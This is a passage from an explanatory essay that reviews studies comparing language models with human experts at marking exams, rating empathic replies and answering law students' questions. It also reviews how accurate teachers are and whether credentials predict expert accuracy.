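One collection consisted of photographs with independently established labels, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works for recognising objects in pictures, where people were right 94% of the time. It is weaker evidence for tasks on which experts share a bias.

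The test can also miss minority views. In simulations with two camps of judges, a model that followed the larger camp usually passed, so Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately when its views matter. The test becomes too easy to pass when people barely agree with one another. A simulated model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

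The South African researchers used a simpler method, adding each model to the panel as a fourth member. Adding GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano made no statistically significant difference to overall agreement. Two Gemini 2.5 models lowered it, partly because they too often accepted that a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. The researchers call the two GPT models "indistinguishable from domain experts", but failing to detect a difference across 24 papers is weaker evidence than showing that any difference must be small, which the replacement tests are designed to do.

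### GCSE answers and university essays

The largest recent comparison of this kind is about GCSEs, the national exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. For *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) collected 32,534 answers from pupils to 328 questions in mock exams run by the authors' company, Medly AI. About 15% of the answers, and 44% of those in maths, included handwriting. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently.

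The models received the question, the mark scheme, the pupil's answer and a one-line instruction to mark it, and ran at their lowest reasoning setting. The researchers calculated a quadratic weighted kappa for each question and averaged the results, giving more weight to questions worth more marks. A model's score is the average of its kappas with the two examiners.

| Subject | Answers | Examiner with examiner | Best model with examiners | Best model |
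|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Language | 899 | 0.65 | 0.75 | GPT-5.5 |
| Maths | 6,013 | 0.84 | 0.86 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Biology, chemistry and physics | 25,622 | 0.69 | 0.74 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

In all three rows, the best model agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. The lead is clear in the sciences but tiny in maths, where the margin of error extends to zero. It is largest in English, but that result rests on only eight questions. Choosing the best of several models after seeing the results also slightly overstates its lead. Small models did about as well as large ones, and marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120.

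These models predicted an examiner's mark better than a second examiner did, but they were probably not perfect markers. If the examiners' disagreements were random and independent, the agreement between an ideal marker and each examiner would be roughly the square root of the examiners' agreement with each other. That would be about 0.81 in English, 0.92 in maths and 0.83 in the sciences, and the best models fell short of all three. However, two examiners are too few to show whether they were typical of examiners in general.

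Two months later, a study of university essays reached a much less favourable conclusion. For *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026), Kay, Rutherford and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays against seven criteria, under four sets of instructions. The human average was 66.1 out of 100. The model's average was higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and instructions, by up to 7.3 marks. Times Higher Education reported this result under the headline *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026).

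How generously the models marked depended on how the researchers set up the task. When the models saw only the rubric and marked the essays one after another in the same chat, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 both averaged about seven marks above the human average. With the same rubric but without the running chat, ChatGPT-4o's average was not significantly different from the human one, and GPT-5.1's was 3.6 marks lower. On the GCSE English essays, some models were noticeably harsh, so AI does not always mark higher than humans.

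The narrow range of the models' marks is more worrying. On average, a model would give about 66 to an essay the human marked at 50, and about 67 to one the human marked at 80. Only one academic marked each essay, so some of the 50s came from harsh marking and some of the 80s from generous marking, and any second marker's marks would tend to fall closer to the middle. But for that to explain nearly all of the narrowing, the academics' marks would have to be close to meaningless. More likely, these models barely separated weak essays from strong ones.

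Kay and colleagues acknowledge that treating human marks as reliable is "possibly flawed" and suggest using a consensus mark instead. Their study had no second human marker, so it can't show whether the models did worse than another human would have. It also used older models than the GCSE study. Its rubric separated grades with words like "good" and "excellent", whereas a GCSE maths mark scheme might award one mark for a correct method and another for the correct answer. Any of these differences could explain why the two studies' results differ.

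### When expert ratings are not the truth

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop treating expert ratings as ground truth for some tasks. They took 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, a group of crowdworkers and three models rated the supporter's replies on 21 questions from four sets of guidelines.

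The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58, but agreement varied widely by question. It was 0.76 on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's experiences, which a reader can check by looking for questions in the text, but only 0.29 on whether a reply "communicated an understanding" of those experiences. When experts disagree this much on a question, a model's low score may be due more to the question's wording than to the model's ability.

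The usual practice is to treat the middle expert rating as correct and count how often the model matches it. Kumar and colleagues show that such scores can be almost arbitrary. They used F1, a common accuracy measure, to compare crowdworkers' ratings with one expert's on a seven-point question about whether a reply would make someone feel accepted. The score was 16 out of 100 when the ratings had to match exactly. When the researchers divided the scale into "low" and "high", the score ranged from 45 to 95 depending on where they divided it.

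They therefore compare kappas. The median kappa was 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, 0.58 among the experts themselves, and 0.33 for crowdworkers. The researchers compared each expert with another individual expert, but compared the model with the middle of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's and so easier to agree with. This slightly inflates the model's figure. The GCSE study avoided the problem by comparing the model with each examiner separately.

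One set of questions asked how far a reply would make the person seeking support feel understood, validated or cared for. That person is surely the best authority on this, and their own ratings were available for some of the questions. The experts' ratings matched them poorly, with a median kappa of 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the crowdworkers. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers may have come closer only because they and the support-seekers both tended to give high ratings. Even so, the experts agreed moderately well with one another and with the model about feelings that the support-seekers mostly didn't report. The experts' ratings may measure skill in supportive communication, but they have low construct validity as a measure of how the support-seekers felt.

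### When models agree with one another

Experts are expensive and don't always agree, but agreement among several models may not be a reliable substitute for their judgement. Models agree with one another a great deal. In the breast cancer study, their written answers overlapped more with one another than with the experts' answers, and more than the experts' answers overlapped among themselves.

The hate speech study found a wider gap between models' agreement with each other and their agreement with experts. Alali and colleagues showed models two replies to the same hateful post and asked which was more coherent, or whether they were equally good. Two of the models, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.76, but OLMo's kappa with the experts was only 0.21. When models judged whether a reply was fit to use without editing, OLMo's agreement with another model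 reached 0.75, while its agreement with the experts was at about chance level.

The researchers inferred the experts' preferences from separate scores for each reply, not from direct comparisons. They counted equal scores as a tie, which happened in about half the pairs, so any model that picked a winner in those pairs disagreed with the experts. The models were also older, with freely downloadable weights. Newer models might come closer to the experts, but this result shows that models can agree strongly with each other while agreeing only weakly with experts.

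Agreement among models, like agreement among experts, is good evidence only when they make different mistakes. Five models that all make the same mistakes are no better than one. Models learn from much of the same text, and developers often train one model on another's output, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

Disagreement among models is more informative than agreement, because on a question with one right answer at least one of them must be wrong. Alali and colleagues suggest using it to choose which items people should examine. Experts would still have to check a sample of the unanimous answers, because a mistake shared by all the models would otherwise go unnoticed.

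## How accurate teachers and professors are, and why their accuracy is a weak benchmark

"More accurate than a teacher" is a less clear standard than it sounds, because teachers' scores vary widely between studies. When researchers tested teachers on the material they teach, average scores ranged from about 85% in one American study to below 50% in one from El Salvador. An average can also leave out a lot about the mistakes teachers made.

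### Teachers who took their pupils' tests

*Understanding Misconceptions* (Sadler and Sonnert, 2016) describes a 20-question multiple-choice test of basic physics and chemistry that 181 American middle-school teachers and 9,556 of their students took. Twelve of the questions had a common misconception among the options, meaning a wrong answer chosen by at least half of the students who got the question wrong. In one sample question, students had to say what happened to the wax of a candle that had burned away. The correct answer, that it turned into invisible gases, was chosen by 17% of students, while 59% thought that all of it had melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder.

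Teachers answered 84.5% of the ordinary questions and 82.5% of the misconception questions correctly. Most teachers who got a misconception question wrong chose the same wrong answer as their students. The teachers also predicted which wrong answer students would choose most often. On the misconception questions, their predictions were right only 42.7% of the time. Picking at random from four wrong options would have given 25%.

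These teachers may have been better than average, because teachers who know the subject poorly have a good reason to drop out of a study that includes a test. Of the 620 who volunteered, 219 followed through and 181 supplied usable data.

In *Teacher Content Knowledge in Developing Countries*, Brunetti, Büchel and colleagues (2020) chose 231 primary-school maths teachers at random in Morazán, a poor rural region of El Salvador, offered each of them $10 to attend, and tested 224. The test had 50 questions on the official curriculum for grades two to six, and the average score was 47%. Ninety per cent of the teachers could add two-digit numbers, but only 45% could find the area of a rectangle, 36% could add two fractions and 12% could find the area of a circle.

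Sixteen Swiss primary teachers took a German translation of the test and averaged 86%. The researchers chose them for convenience, so they may not be typical of Swiss teachers. But they did badly on two topics that Swiss primary schools don't teach, correctly answering 56% of the items on the area of a circle and 19% of those on the distributive law, the rule that a(b + c) = ab + ac.

A single question can show equally large differences between countries. *Africa's Skill Tragedy* (Bietenbeck, Piopiunik and Wiederhold, 2015) used test results from teachers in 13 African countries. One item asked which of four statements is equivalent to x/2 < 7. In Kenya, 83% of teachers chose the correct answer, x < 14, compared with 43% in Lesotho. If the teachers who didn't know the answer guessed at random, only about a quarter of those in Lesotho knew it.

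The way researchers test teachers also affects the result. In an earlier survey, African teachers marked mock tests, and 82% of those in Kenya marked at least 80% of the second- to fourth-grade items correctly. Teachers in Morazán had to solve the problems themselves, and only 14% reached the same threshold. Brunetti and colleagues point out that solving is harder, because a marker gets a hint from the answer on the page. Some of the gap may therefore come from the method.

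### How well teachers judge their pupils

Teachers also have to judge how much each pupil knows, which is a broader task than marking one exam script. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of these judgements by correlating them with pupils' test scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rise exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated. Südkamp and colleagues reviewed 75 studies in 2012 and found a mean correlation of .63 and a median of .53.

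If teachers' judgements and pupils' test scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .63 means that a teacher will rank two randomly chosen pupils in the same order as their scores about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kaufmann (2024) argues in *Teachers' judgment accuracy* that earlier reviews underestimated teachers. A pupil may have a bad day or make lucky guesses, and this random noise lowers the correlation between teachers' judgements and test scores, even if the teacher knows the pupil perfectly. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Across the 122 studies Kaufmann pooled, the observed correlation was .58. Where studies reported reliabilities, they averaged .89 for teachers' judgements and .86 for tests. The correction then gives .58/√(.89 × .86), or about .66, and Kaufmann's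 fuller calculation gives .65.

The corrected figure is barely higher than Südkamp and colleagues' mean of .63 because Kaufmann gave larger studies more weight and so started from a lower figure. It's also debatable how much of the correction teachers deserve. Teachers aren't to blame for noise in the test, and correcting for that alone gives .62. The rest of the increase comes from removing inconsistency in the teachers' own judgements, but that inconsistency still affects pupils, for example when a teacher puts them in the wrong reading group.

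A correlation also doesn't show whether teachers overrate or underrate their pupils. A teacher who overrates every pupil by 20 marks can still have a correlation of 1. These studies also treat the test as correct, so if a teacher knows from a year of lessons that a pupil understands fractions but panics in exams, the disagreement counts as the teacher's error. Kaufmann's correction adjusts for random error in a test, but not for a test that measures the wrong thing.

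### Sixteen law professors and two models

Few studies measure professors' accuracy directly. Professors rarely take exams, and universities have little reason to test them. The most relevant recent study instead measures whose answers professors prefer.

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) reports a Stanford-led study with 16 professors from 14 law schools. The team had invited all 60 professors who had recently taught contract law from a particular American casebook. The 16 who took part were more likely than the full 60 to teach at a top-ranked school, and all but one of them had tenure.

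Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind first-year students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. A quarter asked about a case or statute, a quarter about a legal doctrine and a quarter about the policy behind a rule. The rest were hypotheticals, such as whether someone who promised $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz can call it off when the swimmers are halfway there.

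The professors then each answered ten questions they hadn't written. The researchers asked them to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid looking anything up. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. NotebookLM could draw on the text of the casebook.

Finally, the professors compared the answers. They saw two unlabelled answers at a time, never including their own, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie, but they could flag either answer as so poor that it would harm learning. They made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two models.

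Judges preferred the model's answer to the professor's in 75% of comparisons. All 16 judges preferred the models overall, and the judge who favoured them least chose their answers in 56% of comparisons. Individual professors' win rates against the models ranged from 3% to 51%.

The harm flags showed a similar pattern, with an average rate of 3.5% for the models and 12% for the professors. Each rate is the share of judges who flagged an answer, averaged across answers. An answer that one judge in ten flagged counts as 10%, so the professors' rate doesn't mean that 12% of their answers were harmful. Individual professors ranged from 1% to 40%, but without the professor at 40% their average would still be about 10%.

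The ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* overstates the evidence, since the study involved no students and no tutoring. Julian Nyarko, who led the research, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that "we're not advocating for wholesale adoption of AI tutors".

### Did the models win on style?

Language models write fluently, and a judge might prefer a polished answer to a better one. To guard against this, Salinas and colleagues tidied the typography of all the answers and told the models to write between 50 and 108 words, or up to 155 if the question needed it. That range came from sample answers the professors had written earlier.

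About a quarter of the professors' sample answers were shorter than the minimum length they set for the models, and the middle half fell between 50 and 108 words. This could matter because longer answers tended to win. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, on a logarithmic scale, had nearly twice the odds of winning.

The researchers therefore tested how much of the models' success they could predict from length and six other features, including how easy an answer was to read, how confident it sounded and how often it cited legal authorities. The models still won more often than the seven features together predicted, so length alone is unlikely to explain the result. But software that counts words and phrases can't measure everything about style. A well-chosen example or a smooth transition might impress a judge without changing any of the seven scores.

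The time limit probably matters more. An answer a professor writes in three minutes without looking anything up is a fair sample of what students hear after class, but not of the best a professor can do. Unfamiliar questions don't seem to explain the result, because the win rates hardly changed when the researchers removed the 14 answers, out of 153, whose writers had needed to do research or didn't teach the topic.

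### Preferring an answer is not the same as checking it

The researchers asked the judges to consider clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness to a student, but to choose by overall impression. In a trial run, each choice took about 45 seconds on average. That is enough time to notice a confused explanation, but a judge could easily miss a misquoted section number in an answer that reads well. A clear answer with a small legal error might beat a correct but muddled one, and perhaps it should if the student would understand nothing from the muddled answer.

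The study could also have measured accuracy, because the professors who submitted the questions labelled 24 of the 40 as having one clear answer or a narrow set of compatible ones. Other experts could have checked each reply to those questions and reported how often professors and models were right. Without that check, we can't tell from the 75% win rate whether the professors were right 95% of the time or 70%.

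Salinas and colleagues argue that their judges shared a professional standard, because the judges agreed with one another more often than the lowest rate arithmetically possible, given how often they chose the model. Agreement can't fall below that rate, so exceeding it proves little. Comparing agreement with the rate expected by chance, as kappa does, is more informative.

Gemini's answers won 76% of the time. Two judges who each chose Gemini at random at that rate would agree on about 63% of pairs (0.76² + 0.24²). The professors agreed on about 65% of pairs for doctrine and hypotheticals, 68% for cases and statutes, and 77% for policy. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore nearly 0.4 for policy and only around 0.1 or lower for the rest.

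Many votes taken together still contain useful information. If judges had ignored the quality of the answers, the professors' win rates would all have been close to 25% instead of ranging from 3% to 51%. But a single professor's preference between two answers is a poor guide to what a colleague would choose.

The study also shows that writing and judging are different skills, since professors whose own answers did well were not noticeably better at recognising the answers their colleagues favoured. A professor who explains the Alcatraz race badly in three minutes may still spot a mistake in someone else's explanation, because checking an explanation is easier than writing one. The models' lead in writing answers is therefore no evidence that they would be better at checking answers.

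An earlier study, *Can AI Hold Office Hours?* (Ouellette, Motomura and colleagues, 2025), shows why a human baseline is useful despite these problems. Law professors gave three older AI tools a patent law casebook and graded their answers to 185 questions. They judged 26% of GPT-4o's answers, 14% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 31% of NotebookLM's harmful for learning, and concluded that AI was not ready to hold office hours.

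Those rates are alarming, but the study's abstract gives no rate for human answers to the same questions. In the contracts study, professors' quick answers had an average harm rate of 12%, and one professor's rate reached 40%. The two studies covered different subjects and used different graders, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the professors' results are a reason not to assume that the human rate is zero.

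Models have also improved since both studies. Salinas and colleagues used another model, Llama-4 Maverick, to judge answers from newer systems, and it ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and the human professors last. Maverick agreed with the majority of professors as often as the most typical professor did, so it is a reasonable stand-in for their preferences, but its rankings don't measure how often anyone was right.

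### Why one average says so little

Whether a model is "as accurate as a teacher" depends on which teachers it is compared with, and on which questions. On the same maths test, accuracy was 47% in Morazán and 86% for the Swiss group. Within Morazán, it was 90% for adding two-digit numbers and 12% for finding the area of a circle. A developer could therefore make almost any model look good by choosing a favourable baseline, even if every number reported were true.

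Answering test questions is also a small part of teaching. Sadler and Sonnert measured how much students improved over a year, in units of the standard deviation of their scores at the start. On ordinary questions, students gained 0.77 if their teacher knew the right answer and 0.31 if not. On misconception questions, knowing only the right answer made little difference:

| What the teacher knew | Students' gain on misconception questions |
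|---|---|
| Neither the right answer nor the common wrong one | 0.37 |
| Only the right answer | 0.40 |
| Both the right answer and the common wrong one | 0.56 |

The researchers didn't assign teachers to classes at random, so other qualities of the better-informed teachers may explain some of these differences. Still, it makes sense that a teacher who expects students to think the candle wax has dripped away can plan a lesson that shows them otherwise. A score for correct answers doesn't measure that ability in a teacher or a model. The contracts study provides little evidence about it, because only two of its 40 questions required the tutor to notice and correct a misunderstanding.

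Bietenbeck and colleagues also found evidence that subject knowledge is only part of what makes a teacher effective. They compared each pupil's performance in maths and reading with their teachers' knowledge of those subjects, which removes the effect of anything that helps a pupil equally in both. A rise of one standard deviation in a teacher's knowledge raised pupils' scores by 0.04 standard deviations. If African teachers differ in overall effectiveness as much as American ones do, knowledge accounts for about a quarter of that variation. Brunetti and colleagues found a stronger link in El Salvador, of about 0.1 standard deviations, but their method did less to rule out other explanations.

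Teachers do many things for students besides answering questions, and an accuracy score wouldn't measure them. For example, Above the Law's *Did Chat GPT Just Replace Law School Office Hours* (2026) mentions that a professor who gets to know students in office hours can write them a convincing recommendation.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Two people with the same average score can be wrong in very different ways. Suppose two science teachers each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. One makes ten unrelated mistakes. The other believes that current gets used up as it flows round a circuit, and so misses all ten questions on electric circuits. The first teacher may occasionally tell pupils something wrong in any topic, but the second will teach them circuits wrongly throughout.

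Teachers' systematic mistakes do the most harm when pupils already share them. If a pupil thinks that all the wax from a burned candle has dripped away and asks a teacher to check, a teacher with the same misconception will confirm it. A teacher who makes an unrelated mistake, such as saying that the wax turned into energy, at least shows the pupil that there is something to look into. Sadler and Sonnert found that most teachers who missed a misconception question shared the pupils' misconception.

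Two sources are also more useful together when their mistakes overlap less. Suppose a teacher and a model each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, like those of the two examiners, they may both be wrong on only about one question, and a student who investigates every disagreement could catch nearly all the errors. If they miss the same ten questions in the same way, asking both is no better than asking one, even though their average scores are the same as in the first case.

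### One model, many pupils

Errors spread differently when pupils all ask one source than when they ask separate teachers. Suppose 1,000 teachers each have 30 pupils and each teacher is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. On any question, about 100 teachers will be wrong and about 3,000 of the 30,000 pupils will hear a wrong answer. Suppose instead that all the pupils ask one model, which is right 95% of the time and always gives the same answer to the same question. All 30,000 pupils will then hear a wrong answer on five questions out of 100, and none will on the rest.

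The model misleads fewer pupils on average, 1,500 per question instead of 3,000, but its mistakes are harder to notice. A pupil whose teacher is wrong will eventually meet someone from another class or get a new teacher, and most of these people will have learned the right answer. When everyone has asked the same model, comparing answers makes the wrong one look more certain. If the question is how to dilute an acid safely, 30,000 pupils making the same mistake is also a different kind of problem from a few pupils in each school making different mistakes.

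When all the errors are in one model, one correction can reach everyone, whereas fixing the same misconception in 100 teachers requires finding each of them first. Whether the model is safer therefore depends partly on whether someone is looking for its mistakes and can correct them quickly.

The example exaggerates the contrast. Teachers who learned from the same textbooks often make the same mistakes. Pupils use different models, and one model can give different answers when a question is reworded. But a model's answers can also be very stable, as Litwin and Parente found with their diagnostic puzzles. Reporting only average accuracy for a teacher and a model leaves out this difference in how their errors spread.

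### When "I don't know" is worth more than a guess

A good teacher sometimes says "I don't know", and a plain accuracy score counts that the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a teacher answers 85 questions out of 100 correctly, gets three wrong and says "I don't know" to 12. A model answers all 100, getting 92 right and eight wrong. The model leads by seven points on accuracy alone.

If each wrong answer loses c marks and "I don't know" loses none, the teacher scores 85 − 3c and the model scores 92 − 8c.

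| Cost of a wrong answer | Teacher | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 92 |
| 1 | 82 | 84 |
| 1.4 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| 2 | 79 | 76 |
| 3 | 76 | 68 |

The model gives seven more right answers than the teacher but five more wrong ones, so if a right answer earns one mark, they tie when a wrong answer loses 7/5, or 1.4, marks. The model is the better choice for a pub quiz, but the teacher is better for a question about which household chemicals are safe to mix, where a wrong answer may do far more damage than a right one does good.

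An "I don't know" might also deserve a penalty if it leaves a student stuck the night before an exam. A penalty of a quarter of a mark would raise the mistake penalty at which the teacher and the model tie from 1.4 marks to 2. But a conscientious teacher may look up the answer and come back with it the next day. If that produces ten more right answers and no new mistakes, the teacher has 95 right and three wrong, and scores higher than the model however heavily mistakes are penalised.

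Models can also decline to answer. To maximise its expected score, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), where c is the number of marks lost for a wrong answer. That threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses one mark and 75% if it loses three. Suppose the model in the example withholds its ten least confident answers, six of which would have been wrong. It now has 88 right and two wrong, and scores higher than the teacher under either penalty. This requires good calibration, because a model that is equally confident in its right and wrong answers has no basis for choosing which to withhold. Salinas and colleagues recommend that AI tutors refuse to answer when uncertain and refer difficult questions to the instructor.

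### The teacher a student would otherwise ask

These objections matter less to a student deciding whom to ask than to someone measuring how accurate professors are in general. A student with a question about contracts at ten in the evening can ask a model, email the professor or ask a friend. For that decision, the model should be compared with whoever the student would otherwise ask, however unrepresentative or fallible that person may be.

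From this point of view, the three-minute limit in the contracts study is a strength, because students do get quick answers after class and hardly any get an hour of a professor's research. The judges also chose which of two answers they would rather a student received, which is close to the student's practical problem. The study gives students good reason to think that, on short questions about first-year contracts, a model's answer will usually be at least as helpful as a quick one from a professor.

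Availability can matter more than accuracy. Suppose a professor is right 95% of the time but a student can ask them only 40 of 100 questions, while a model is right 85% of the time and always available. The student gets 38 right answers and 2 wrong ones from the professor, or 85 right and 15 wrong from the model. By the scoring rule above, the model is the better source unless a wrong answer loses more than about 3.6 marks.

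The argument is strongest in places with the weakest teachers. In Morazán, schools cancel about 26% of lessons and most teachers can't find the area of a circle, so even a mediocre source of help might be an improvement. Brunetti and colleagues cite an experiment there in which extra maths lessons with educational software (not a language model) raised pupils' scores by about 0.1 standard deviations more than the same number of extra lessons with a teacher. They estimate that improving the teacher's own maths by 1.1 standard deviations would have had the same effect. They expect the software's advantage to shrink where teachers know the subject reasonably well.

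That expectation also limits what the argument can prove. If the nearest teacher is right 40% of the time and a model is right 60% of the time, a student who can ask only one of them should ask the model, but the model will still be wrong on two questions out of five. The student may also have better options, such as using a textbook or asking both and checking where they disagree. The result applies only to students with similar alternatives. A model that is clearly worth using in Morazán may offer little to a pupil of the best Swiss teacher, even though it gives both students the same answers.

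## Whether credentials predict accuracy in people

Because teachers and professors vary so much, most people rely on credentials to choose a reliable one. A credential is a degree, licence, title or exam pass taken as evidence of competence. Test makers also rely on credentials when they recruit professors or people with doctorates to write an answer key or set an expert baseline, and many ask for years of experience as well. Credentials and experience are reasonable ways to tell experts from lay people, but they help much less in deciding which of two experts is more likely to be right.

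### Status and accuracy in six workshops

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) compared experts' reputations with their accuracy. Six workshops in Australia and New Zealand brought together 123 people from fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Each group included relative novices and people with decades of experience. Participants briefly described their backgrounds, in some workshops for only about a minute. Everyone then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and each of the others would answer questions about the workshop's topic. A person's status was the average rating the others gave them.

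Participants next estimated five to ten quantities that the researchers could check, for example against unpublished experimental results. For each quantity they gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. They then saw one another's estimates, discussed the differences, and privately answered again. The researchers scored the best guesses by their distance from the truth, on a scale that kept any one extreme guess from dominating the results.

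Status correlated with experience in every workshop (0.49 to 0.84). Publications and qualifications each correlated significantly with status in only two workshops, partly because everyone in some groups had a relevant postgraduate degree. People largely agreed about each other's status, and their ratings of themselves closely matched the ratings they received (0.68 to 0.94).

Status was a much poorer guide to accuracy. In this table, a positive correlation means that people with higher status gave more accurate answers:

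| Workshop | People | Questions | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| 2. Biosecurity | 24 | 10 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| 3. Frog biology | 13 | 8 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| 4. Public health | 25 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 5. Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 6. Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of the 12 correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the accurate experts is to test them.

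### A weak guide is still a guide

These groups were too small to rule out a useful link. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and workshop 5 fell just short of that after discussion. Four of the six correlations were positive before discussion and five were positive afterwards, although one of those five was almost zero.

The average correlation between status and accuracy across the six workshops, giving larger groups more weight, is about 0.18 in both rounds. After discussion, the margin of error runs from just below zero to about 0.36. If status and accuracy both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.18 means that the higher-status member of a random pair is more accurate about 56% of the time. By comparison, teachers rank a pair of their pupils correctly about 72% of the time.

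The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because a handful of questions measures accuracy only roughly. Kaufmann's correction for noisy tests applies here too. If the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.18/√0.5, or about 0.25, and the higher-status expert would be the more accurate of the two 58% of the time.

The study also provides less evidence about degrees than its conclusion implies. Burgman and colleagues report correlations between accuracy and status, and in four of the six workshops status had little to do with qualifications. The results are therefore more informative about reputation than about whether people with doctorates are more accurate than people without them.

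### What discussion and averaging added

Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops. The change in workshop 3 came largely from several of its most experienced members, who became much more accurate once the group had clarified the questions and heard other opinions. They may have known more than the others from the start but misunderstood the questions.

The average of a group's final answers was usually at least as accurate as its best-regarded member, and often much more accurate. Workshop 5 was an exception, as its best-regarded member was the second most accurate and slightly beat the average. However, the researchers compared the best-regarded member's answers from before the discussion with the group's average from after it, so part of the group's advantage comes from the discussion, which would probably have helped that member too. No group answered twice without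 a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

### Political forecasters

The best-known evidence against credentials comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from experts on politics and economics for nearly 20 years. An expert might have to spread ten points over three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

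Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, summarise the results of about 28,000 predictions by some 280 experts. The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Accuracy was related to how the experts thought, but not to their qualifications. Those who drew on many sources and often said "maybe" beat those who applied one big idea to everything. Gardner and Tetlock write that knowledge stops improving predictions at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and that beyond this level the predictive value of doctorates and professorships is "disconcertingly close to zero".

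The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2007), objected that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for a random guesser. Tetlock deliberately left out questions that he thought any expert would get right, and he supplied sensible options, so a random guesser could not predict something absurd. If the questions had included basic facts about how a parliament works, the experts would have scored far better than the random guesser.

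Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, add that the original study gave experts little reason to do their best, because it had no public winners and promised everyone anonymity. They describe a later tournament of more than 200 questions, which an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2013. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 (0.3²) if it happens and 0.49 (0.7²) if it doesn't.

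Tetlock's team, which won the forecasting tournament, moved the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into elite teams each year. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average the following year, but they didn't. The elite teams may have helped their members improve, so the result doesn't isolate individual talent. Still, past accuracy predicted later accuracy. Short training in avoiding common errors of judgement improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did working in teams or prediction markets.

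Burgman took part in what appears to be the same tournament. He says in the University of Melbourne's *Harnessing the power of experts* that all five research groups found that experience, publications and status did not predict accuracy, and that only a person's record on similar questions did.

### Doctors' years in practice

*Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) found little support for people's tendency to trust experienced doctors. In 32 of the 62 studies reviewed, doctors who had practised longer gave lower-quality care, and in only one did they do better on every outcome. One likely reason is that treatments change and some doctors still rely on what they learned in training.

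A newer review of 52 studies, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, found no clear link between experience and overall quality of care, but more experienced doctors provided safer care, especially in surgery.

Experience probably helps a lot at first and then less and less. *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen* (2006) tested 263 trainee doctors in Japan on written cases. The quality of their answers rose quickly over the first 100 to 200 patients they had treated, then levelled off. Performance may decline late in a career. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* (2022), which pools earlier studies, found that patients of older surgeons were about 14% more likely to die than patients of middle-aged surgeons, while patients of young surgeons were about 2% more likely to die.

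If skill rises, flattens and later falls, the correlation between years of experience and skill can be close to zero even though the early years matter a lot. An employer could learn something from the difference between one and five years of experience, but almost nothing from the difference between 15 and 25.

Patients' outcomes are also a noisy measure of a doctor's skill, so a real difference between two doctors could easily go unnoticed. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (2025), a study of the American medical licensing exam, attributes 5% of the variation in patients' risk of dying to differences between doctors and 12% to differences between hospitals.

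### Teachers' degrees

Research on teachers suggests that the subject of a degree matters more than its level. Sancassani (2022), in *The Effect of Teacher Subject-Specific Qualifications on Student Science Achievement*, reviews many studies, nearly all American, in which advanced degrees and general teaching certificates did little to predict how much a teacher's pupils learned. Qualifications in the subject taught were somewhat better predictors, though less consistent ones. In one study, pupils scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher in maths and English if their teacher had a certificate in that subject, but a certificate in biology made no difference.

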